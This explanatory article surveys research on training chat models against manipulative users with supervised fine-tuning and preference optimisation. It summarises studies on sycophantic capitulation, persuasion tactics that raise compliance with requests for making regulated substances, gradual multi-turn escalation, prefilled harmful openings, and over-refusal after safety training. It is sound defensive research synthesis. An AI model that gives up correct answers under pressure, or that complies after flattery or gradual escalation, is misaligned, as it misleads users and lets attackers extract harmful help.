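# Training chat models to resist manipulative users with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

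## Manipulative users and the two training stages

A chat model is a language model that replies to people in conversation, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer trains it to answer correctly, decline certain requests and treat users decently. Users can sometimes undo any of this without technical skill, by insisting, flattering, claiming credentials or asking for slightly more with each message. Developers can respond by adding filters around the model, including standing instructions in every conversation, or changing the model itself. One way to change the model is staged training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by preference optimisation. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In preference optimisation, the resulting model learns to favour better replies over worse ones.

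### Manipulation, argument and technical exploits

A user manipulates a chat model when they try to change its answer or conduct by pressure, deception, flattery, false authority or gradual escalation, without giving it a good reason. Most of the difficulty is in that last condition. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that influence people, between persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them.

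Whether a user counts as manipulative depends on what they put forward, regardless of their intent. If a user correctly points out that the model dropped a minus sign in the third line of a calculation, they have given it a reason to change its answer, and it should. A user who replies "you're wrong" four times has given no reason, even if they sincerely believe it. A model that never changed its answer for anyone would resist manipulation perfectly, but it would be impossible to correct.

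Research papers often use the word "persuasion", which is broader than "manipulation". *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) follows the social sciences in defining persuasion as intentional communication that aims to alter someone's beliefs, values or attitudes while leaving them free to decide. This definition covers both honest argument and flattery. Experiments on "persuading" models to break their rules mostly concern manipulation, because they use tactics such as compliments and invented credentials, which are no reason to grant a dangerous request.

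Some technical exploits add a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader but that a search program has found to push a model towards compliance. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam compared such attacks with persuasive ones by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The prompts with meaningless strings scored about 15,900 and the persuasive ones about 24. A filter that blocks gibberish will stop the prompts with meaningless strings but not the persuasive ones, which is one reason to train the model to resist manipulation in its own replies.

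### Three failures

In the most familiar failure, which researchers call capitulation, a model drops a correct answer it has given because the user objects. For example, a user sets a seating puzzle, and the model correctly works out that Ana sits by the window. The user says twice that it is surely Ben, and the model apologises and agrees. Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of what is correct or right.

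How often models give in to a user depends heavily on the question. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight current models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three more turns. The models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, and in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the wrong answer takes several clues. Much of the 29.7% is not strictly capitulation, because the models had no sound answer to defend on puzzles they could not solve. They gave way in 35.5% of conversations about those puzzles, compared with 3.5% for hard puzzles they could reliably solve. When the user wanted backing for a personal decision, with no correct answer to check, the models went along 77.0% of the time.

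A second failure is helping with a harmful request after gradual pressure. A mild example is a tutoring model whose developer has told it not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for an outline, then for an opening sentence to each paragraph, then for "just a bit more" under each one. No single request looks like asking for the essay, but after ten messages the model has written it. On a dangerous subject, the same gradual approach gets the model to produce material it would have refused if the user had asked for it outright.

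The third failure concerns how the model treats the user. A user asks for frank comments on a poem and complains that each reply is too soft, until the model calls them talentless. The reply contains no dangerous information, but it harms the user. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that classic persuasion tactics made GPT-4o mini, an older model, more likely to grant certain requests, including requests to insult the user. An insult on request is a milder failure than gradually starting to belittle someone over a long exchange.

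### How developers make a chat model

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of human text. It can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them. In SFT, developers teach it this habit by collecting conversations with good replies and training the model to give each token of those replies a higher probability. Preference optimisation then trains the model on comparisons between replies. In one version, a separate model learns to score replies, and the chat model is trained to produce replies that score highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chat model learns directly from pairs of replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

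To train resistance, a developer runs the last two steps on manipulative conversations. Each conversation needs a safe response, which is the reply the developer wants at that point, whether a refusal, a correction or supportive help. In the seating puzzle, the SFT example would be a reply that stays with Ana and points to the clue that rules Ben out. The preference pair would set that reply against one that apologises and switches to Ben. Both replies follow the same conversation, so they differ in whether the model holds firm or gives in.

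### Why earlier turns steer later ones

Before each reply, a chat model reads all the earlier turns of the conversation, including its own, and continues from there. It keeps no private memory of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its programming interface as stateless, so by default a developer's software sends the entire history with every request. (A trial option stores the history on Anthropic's side for a few minutes.) A developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will treat them as part of the conversation it is continuing.

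*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change from p(y | x), the probability of reply y to question x with nothing before it, to p(y | x, c), the probability of the same reply after accumulated context c. Someone may cause the shift deliberately, but it can also arise when a model has merely read a lot of material during a task, so a shift alone does not prove manipulation. To find out which turn caused the shift, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) proposes replacing a single earlier reply by the model, replaying the user's recorded messages and comparing how the conversations end.

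Earlier turns in a conversation can have a large effect on whether a model complies with a request, and the direction of that effect can differ between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ended each conversation with one of 60 requests for a negative opinion about some class of institution, and varied only what came before the request. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the request stood alone, 10.8% after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and 65.8% after it had refused a more extreme version of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 24.7% of the time when the request stood alone, but only 1.7% after refusing the more extreme version.

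### The PNAS study of persuasion

The best-known evidence that ordinary social tactics work on models is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, and every request was for help making a regulated substance. For each of seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length and tone that did not. They used six substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, for a total of 126,000.

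Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The lift was positive in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. By principle, the pooled rates were these:

| Principle | What it draws on | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier step | 47% | 83% |
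| Liking | Praise and warmth | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Commitment, which raises compliance the most, involves getting the model to grant a milder request of the same kind earlier in the conversation. Jordan's harmless opening question lowered compliance, which suggests that commitment depends on this precedent and that an earlier friendly exchange is not enough. The effect of persuasion can be larger in single cases than on average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that an appeal to a family tie raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one of the substances.

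A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's replies, graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", so they include answers that left out key quantities. Human raters checked a sample of 70 conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. After a pilot, the researchers chose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but 35.3% is therefore not the rate at which these models help with dangerous chemistry in general.

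Compliance in the control column ranges from 19% to 57% with the same models and the same substances, so the wording and format that the paired prompts shared changed compliance at least as much as most of the principles did. Comparing the prompts within each pair is therefore much sounder than comparing rows, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models comply far less when they detect a persuasion attempt, and that the team had to make its cues less conspicuous. In the preliminary work on GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, far more than the later 16-point increase. Some of that difference may reflect progress, but the older model was smaller, did not reason before answering and faced easier requests.

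### What newer models do

The three models in the PNAS study are the lighter ones in their makers' ranges. Researchers have since tested several newer models against related tactics, though not with the same seven-principle design. In August 2026, Jordan tested nine models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three from the PNAS study. Following a refused request with a smaller one raised compliance on four Anthropic models, lowered it on three models from three companies, and made no clear difference on the other two. Jordan also tried the tactic on requests that six of the models had refused in public benchmarks, many of them for usable instructions or code, and found no significant increase in compliance on any model.

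In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested models' actions instead of their answers. They gave 30 models office tools and 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, with or without one added sentence of social pressure. Under neutral standing instructions, the models took the harmful action in 12.3% of cases without pressure. With pressure, the rate ranged from 10.7%, for an appeal to what colleagues do, to 15.1%, for a claim that someone had already approved the request. An explicit ethical instruction had a much larger effect, reducing harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8% across all conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no substantive tool calls on these requests, even though the PNAS team had easily swayed Claude Haiku 4.5. The most likely explanation is that the PNAS team chose requests on which models already wavered, where social pressure can change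 behaviour more easily than on requests a model firmly refuses.

Yang and colleagues also found that models adopted the user's answer slightly more often after plain repetition (15.0% of conversations) than after emotional appeals (13.2%) or fallacious arguments (12.9%), which suggests that a user doesn't need clever wording to sway a model. Maximum reasoning cut concessions on hard puzzles to zero in both models they tried, whereas reasoning did not protect the PNAS models. These findings are compatible because a model can check a puzzle by reasoning, but it can't establish that way whether a stranger's credentials are real.

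Current models resist manipulation in many cases but not in others. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, "I'd be surprised if the problem ever goes away completely". What can staged training do about the cases where models fail?

A developer who sees a model improve after both stages cannot tell whether preference optimisation contributed anything unless someone has also trained the same model with SFT alone. A model trained to resist manipulation may also refuse harmless requests or reject valid corrections. These effects are hard to measure, because the choice of requests and a few words of framing changed the rates considerably in the experiments above. Most controlled comparisons of the stages use models of under 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so even clear results may not hold for much larger commercial models.

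## Where the tendency to give in comes from

Some stage of training makes chat models prone to giving in, and developers use the same kinds of stages to fix the problem, so it matters which stage causes it. If preference optimisation teaches models to give in, for example, adding more of it could make the problem worse. In 2026, five research groups compared models from different points in training and reached conclusions that seem to contradict one another. Much, but not all, of the disagreement comes from how they measured giving in.

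### Do human raters reward agreement?

The most common explanation is that the people who rate replies prefer those that agree with them. The best-known evidence is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five sometimes gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it had not made on 98% of questions.

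To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a regression predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour. When the team optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, which had been trained partly on human ratings, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. All five assistants had already been trained on human feedback, so testing them could not show how they would have behaved without it.

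In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf along with two newer datasets, and also checked whether the user's claims were valid. In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Raters often favoured agreement where the user was right. In hh-rlhf, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points. Raters seem to reward agreement, but the effect is modest and depends on who is rating, so it may not be the main cause of the tendency to give in.

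### Gap, push and flip

A more direct approach is to test the same model before and after each training stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from particular points in training). The checkpoints come from five lineages of 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage starts from a base model, which has only been pretrained, and Tülu 3 shares its base with Llama-3.1. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, the team could also test the model after SFT and again after DPO. For the other three, it could only compare the base with the released model.

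The team showed the model each question from four multiple-choice sets with and without an extra sentence claiming that one of the options was the answer. They varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they put it. The team read the probability of each option letter directly from the model, so they didn't need a judge model.

These probabilities yield two quantities. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

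gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer. The push must be at least as large as the original gap for this to happen, though even then the model may choose a third option. Yao and colleagues call the original gap the model's firmness on that question.

Suppose a claim has a push of 1.5. One model gives its own answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested answer 0.20, so its gap is log(0.50/0.20), or 0.92. The push is larger than the gap, so the model flips. Another model gives its own answer 0.90 and the suggested one 0.02, a gap of 3.81. After the same push, its gap is still 2.31, which makes its own answer about ten times as likely as the suggested one. Someone who counted only flips would call the second model resistant, although the claim reduced both gaps by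 the same amount.

Post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining, made the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second two to twenty times as large. In OLMo-2 the lead grew at every stage, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed: 56% for the base model, 56% after SFT and 58% after DPO. When a false claim appeared in the same prompt as the question, released models therefore flipped their answers less often than their base models, even though the claim moved them just as far. A larger lead also makes a wrong answer harder to correct, so a low flip rate alone is weak evidence that a model handles disagreement well.

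### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues found two behaviours that seem to arise at different points in training. The first, deference to a claim in the prompt, was present in every base model. The base models also ranked sources in much the same way as the released models trained from them. For instance, they deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The team checked ten such comparisons for each lineage and dataset, and the base and released models deferred more to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

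Some of this movement comes from the mention of an option rather than trust in a source. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it moved the answer between half as far and just as far as a professor's statement did. Post-training increased the source's effect in three model families. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, a professor's or the user's claim moved the answer two to four log-odds units further than a bare mention, compared with about one unit in the base models. In the Llama-3.1 lineage, this difference stayed roughly the same after post-training.

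The second behaviour is capitulation in conversation, where the model drops its answer after the user expresses doubt without offering a reason or another answer. The team sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness. The three base models that it could test (Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) dropped at most 20% of their answers in almost every fifth, and close to none in the firmest. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint capitulated more than its base model, including those post-trained with SFT alone.

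Naming a wrong answer had a much stronger effect. When the user said, in the same prompt as the question, that they thought the answer was some other option, post-trained checkpoints switched to it on 12–52% of the questions they had got right. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, the checkpoints switched on 61–100%. Firmness gave little protection in most checkpoints. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers after SFT, after DPO and on release, and Tülu 3 gave up between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage. Qwen2.5's released model gave up only about a quarter, so post-training doesn't have to produce a model that yields regardless of how sure it was.

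The base models varied more when the user proposed a different answer. Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers, whereas Llama-3.1's switched on about half of all questions, however firm its original answer was. The claim that models rarely give in before post-training therefore holds when the user simply objects, but less clearly when the user also proposes a different answer.

### What SFT and DPO each change

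SFT was enough to make both Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 give in to a bare objection. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT, and DPO reduced the tendency. OLMo-2 gave in more often after DPO than after SFT, and the released model gave in more often still.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, attribute more of this tendency to the preference stage. They used 1,000 questions that every model in their study first answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections that did not suggest another answer. In OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, the capitulation rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO. They trace the rise to which models wrote the preference pairs. In Tülu 3, however, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%, the same direction that Yao and colleagues report.

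Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested both of these lineages and a smaller one, SmolLM3, on three existing benchmarks. The first challenges correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the second measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and the third measures whether advice protects the user's self-image instead of being frank. The table gives the results of both studies, in per cent, for OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Higher numbers mean the model gave in more. The released models have had a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

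| Test | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without an alternative (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | not tested | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | not tested | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | not tested | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | not tested | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Elaborate rebuttals (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
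| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Stated opinions (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice (Yang, Zehr and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

DPO raised OLMo 3's score on four of the five tests and lowered Tülu 3's on four of the five. The exception for OLMo 3 was the test in which the objection names a wrong answer, where the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, leaving little room for an increase. A researcher who looked only at how OLMo 3 responds to vague objections would conclude that preference optimisation makes the tendency to give in worse, while the same test on Tülu 3 alone would suggest that it partly corrects it.

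Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that in all nine of their comparisons, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the model after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Human raters may still be part of the cause, because much of the SFT data for these models came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training. The new models may have learned the preferences of the commercial models' raters from the example replies.

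### Why the studies disagree about base models

Studies disagree most sharply about what models do before any post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested base and released models from five families on questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. In four families, the base model flipped its answer on at most 4% as many questions as the released model did. In OLMo-2, the only family they followed stage by stage, the flip rate on questions the model knew rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. They conclude that post-training largely shapes this weakness.

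Yao and colleagues argue that the two studies are compatible because a claim can shift a base model's probabilities without changing its answer. This explains only part of the conflict. For claims in the same prompt as the question, Yao and colleagues found that released models change their answers less often than their base models do, while Gupta and colleagues found that they change them far more often, even though the studies share four model families. Both results are about changed answers, so the difference between shifting probabilities and changing answers can't explain why they point in opposite directions.

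The cues probably explain part of why base models changed their answers so rarely in one study and so readily in the other. Only one of the seven cues in the study by Gupta and colleagues is a user suggesting an answer. The others include irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier reply by the model, which the released OLMo-2 followed about 99% of the time. The team also tried to predict, from the base models' internal activity, which questions would make the released models change their answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the prediction scored 0.70 with a user's suggestion and 0.54 for the same questions without it. For five of the other cues, it averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. These results fit the view that base models already register a user's claim, but they do not settle why the two studies differ.

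Two other studies found that base models often give in. In the table, OLMo 3's base model gave in to 78.4% of the elaborate rebuttals, more than at any later stage. Those rebuttals go well beyond a bare objection, escalating to claims of authority, justifications and citations. The models also replied in free text graded by a judge model, and the researchers had to filter out the malformed replies that base models often write.

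*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the largest study, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer, a verdict that some action was morally wrong or acceptable, so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. They then measured how much more often the model dropped this verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In most lineages the effect was present before post-training, which then changed it by a median of 11 percentage points, upwards in some lineages and downwards in others.

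This may conflict less with the results of Yao and colleagues than it seems to. When only two verdicts are possible, even a vague objection to one implies the other, so every objection in this study gave the model more information than a bare objection would on a question with four options. Yao and colleagues report that their base models resisted less well on the one dataset with two-option questions, as this explanation would predict.

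The label "base model" is less clear than it used to be, because developers now often mix instruction-style examples into the later part of pretraining. When such data entered OLMo 3's training, the effect that Huang and Cai measured rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, it was 10 points in the base model and 27 after SFT. The one base model that flipped readily in Gupta and colleagues' tests was Qwen2.5's, whose developers had used chat models to filter and partly to write its pretraining data. These results are consistent with models learning to give in from instruction-style data, whichever stage it enters at, but two other models are counterexamples. K2-Horizon, another open model, gave in from the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai could test. In SmolLM3, the stage between pretraining and SFT cut the rate of giving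 in to rebuttals from 65.9% to 24.5%, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. None of these studies varied the instruction data while holding everything else fixed, so they show when the tendency changed but not what caused the change.

Results also depend on the kind of pressure applied. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked released models how confident scientists are in various climate claims. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% when the user cited experts who disagreed. A Llama-3 model's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% under the same appeal, but dropped to 14.7% when the user simply sounded sceptical.

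### Consequences for staged training

Almost all of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary SFT, these models usually give in to users, and ordinary preference optimisation can make this better or worse. There is no good reason to avoid either stage altogether, but a developer who wants a resistant model can't assume that the SFT checkpoint is a neutral starting point. That checkpoint usually also serves as the reference model, the frozen copy against which DPO measures change. Yao and colleagues repeated their single-prompt tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found similar results for firmness and push, but they tested capitulation in conversation only on the smaller models.

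Post-training also seems to determine which questions a model gives in on, even where the overall tendency to give in predates it. Huang and Cai compared two models built on the same Llama-3.1 base: Meta's released version and Hermes-3, from another developer. In one test story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the models were given an opposing opinion, the probability of dropping their verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. For a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the team also listed the fifth of questions on which the released model was most sensitive to pressure. A list drawn up from the same model's DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, while one from a different model with the same base was 50% correct. To find a model's weak points, developers therefore need to test that model or its previous checkpoint, because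 results from another model with the same base are a poor substitute.

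## Supervised fine-tuning on safe responses

Small chat models still tend to give in to manipulative users after ordinary SFT, but developers can use the same procedure to train them to resist if they choose the right conversations. Most of the effort goes into preparing these conversations.

### Preparing the data

The developer first collects manipulative conversations, often by adapting requests from existing datasets. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) started with 4,994 harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them in slang and dialect, or with persuasion tactics such as expert endorsements. For longer conversations, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used five published multi-turn attack methods.

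Safe responses can come from a person, another model, or the model being trained. For the SFT model in their comparison, Ma and colleagues collected the model's own refusals and helpful replies.

The developer also mixes in harmless conversations with helpful replies. When Yang, Shi and colleagues left these out, both of their models' scores fell to zero on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Attack success rates also fell to almost zero, because a model that refuses every request refuses the harmful ones too. The right proportion is a matter of judgement. Ma and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, while Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used four harmless prompts for every safety prompt in their SFT runs. Ma and colleagues also matched their harmless conversations to the harmful ones in length and style, so that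 the model couldn't learn to treat a long conversation as a sign of harm.

### The loss and the mask

During training, the developer joins each conversation into one sequence of tokens, w₁ to w_T, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the actual token at position t, given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty that shrinks as the model assigns the reply a higher probability. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the reply that the model should learn and 0 for all others.

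The model still reads the masked tokens as context but is not trained to produce them. Without the mask, it would also learn to write the user's manipulative messages. Developers can mask the assistant's earlier replies as well. This is essential when the safe response comes after the model has already given in, because training would otherwise reinforce the lapse. Ma and colleagues, who train their main model with reinforcement learning, also update it only on the final reply. They argue that the early turns of a gradual attack are easy to answer and would dominate the training signal.

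Suppose the safe response to the user's second objection in the seating puzzle starts "It is still Ana". The model might give "It" a probability of 0.02 and "You're", as in "You're right", a probability of 0.60. The loss on the first token is −log 0.02, or 3.9. After "It is still", the model might give "Ana" a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.1. Training mostly changes the predictions the model gets wrong, so it changes the opening far more than the rest.

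### What imitation leaves out

A model can learn the content and style of a good reply from examples of safe responses. For instance, it can learn to stay friendly without apologising for a mistake it hasn't made.

SFT discourages the tempting reply only indirectly. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "It" leaves less for "You're". But the loss on that token is the same whether the remaining probability is on "You're" or on an acceptable opening. SFT also doesn't train the model on how to continue after "You're right", because those words never appear in the safe response. A preference pair would include them in the rejected reply.

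Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with either SFT or ORPO, which trains a model to imitate the chosen reply and penalises the rejected one. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in several formats, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with SFT and to 1.2% with ORPO. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 72.1% to 31.0% with SFT and to 0.0% with ORPO. SFT came closer to ORPO on Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell from 33.3% to 7.4% with SFT and to 3.8% with ORPO. SFT did less well on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where the three models' attack success rates were 35–48% with SFT and 3–22% with ORPO. SFT also made all three models refuse many more harmless requests.

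The rejected replies may not explain all of this difference, because the ORPO runs used 11,179 prompts and the SFT runs used 20,000, most of them harmless. Ma and colleagues trained models with SFT and DPO on the same conversations. Averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely 59.9% of the time before training, 75.9% after SFT and 69.4% after DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 59.9% and 80.2%. In models of this size, SFT alone gives some resistance, but whether a preference method gives more depends on the model and the data.

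### Shallow alignment and recovery examples

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment, where alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

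p(h | x) = p(first token of h | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero just by making the model less likely to start one. If a reply does start badly, the model is still as likely to continue it harmfully as it was before training.

Their evidence came from models that are now old. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a set of harmful instructions. Forcing its replies to begin with a short refusal phrase reduced this to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, without any safety training. The safety-trained chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with one of two stock phrases, and its token probabilities differed from the base model's mostly in the first few positions. When the team forced it to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it went on to produce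 harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

SFT examples rarely show a reply that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses, so the model seldom sees how to recover. Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. In half of the training cases, they placed the first k tokens of the harmful reply before the refusal, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100. The loss for these was −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h), which trained the model to produce the refusal but not the harmful opening. They also included harmless instructions answered by the original model. After this training, when a reply was forced to begin with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 2.8–4.5% of the time, down from 42.1–57.0%. Its win rate on a general test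 of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Users of a chat product can't normally write the first words of the model's reply. Ma and colleagues argue that gradual pressure has much the same effect as writing them, because by the time the user makes the harmful request, a compliant opening has become the natural way to continue.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since explained why training concentrates on the opening. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later tokens have high probability and contribute little to the updates in either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Their proof assumes that the later tokens' probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the average was closer to 0.5, but still much higher than at the start of the reply.

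The model may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment (2025)* reports that when researchers insert the marker that opens an assistant turn, the model's internal activity at that marker separates harmful replies from harmless ones, and does so more clearly as the reply goes on. Training can also affect later parts of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment (2026)*, presenting preference pairs in a planned order made DPO suppress unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models.

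Ma and colleagues exploit the importance of a reply's opening instead of trying to reduce it. Their model begins each reply with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's behaviour mostly in the assessment and around the decision, and much less in the rest of the reply.

Researchers disagree about how far the idea of shallow alignment extends. *Beyond Safe Data (2026)* treats shallowness as a basic property of post-training and calls deep alignment an open challenge. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that post-training changes only style. The second reading seems safer, since how much training changes the later parts of a reply clearly depends on the data and method.

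### Consistency training

Many models already answer well when nobody is pressing them. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used such answers as the safe responses for training. In an example from their blog post about the work, the developer asks the model "What is 2+2?" and records its answer, "4". The developer then adds a sentence to the prompt claiming that a maths expert usually answers 5, and uses SFT to train the model to give its original answer to this new prompt. Nobody has to write the safe response, and if the developer changes how the model should answer, new training data will reflect the change.

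The team compared this with SFT on answers from older models, which they call stale data. They also tried DPO, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen reply and its answer to the pressured prompt as the rejected one. A fourth method, activation consistency training, trains the model's internal activations on the pressured prompt to match those on the clean one, instead of training on its replies. The table gives the results in per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The first two columns of figures come from training against sycophancy, and the last two from separate training against disguised harmful requests.

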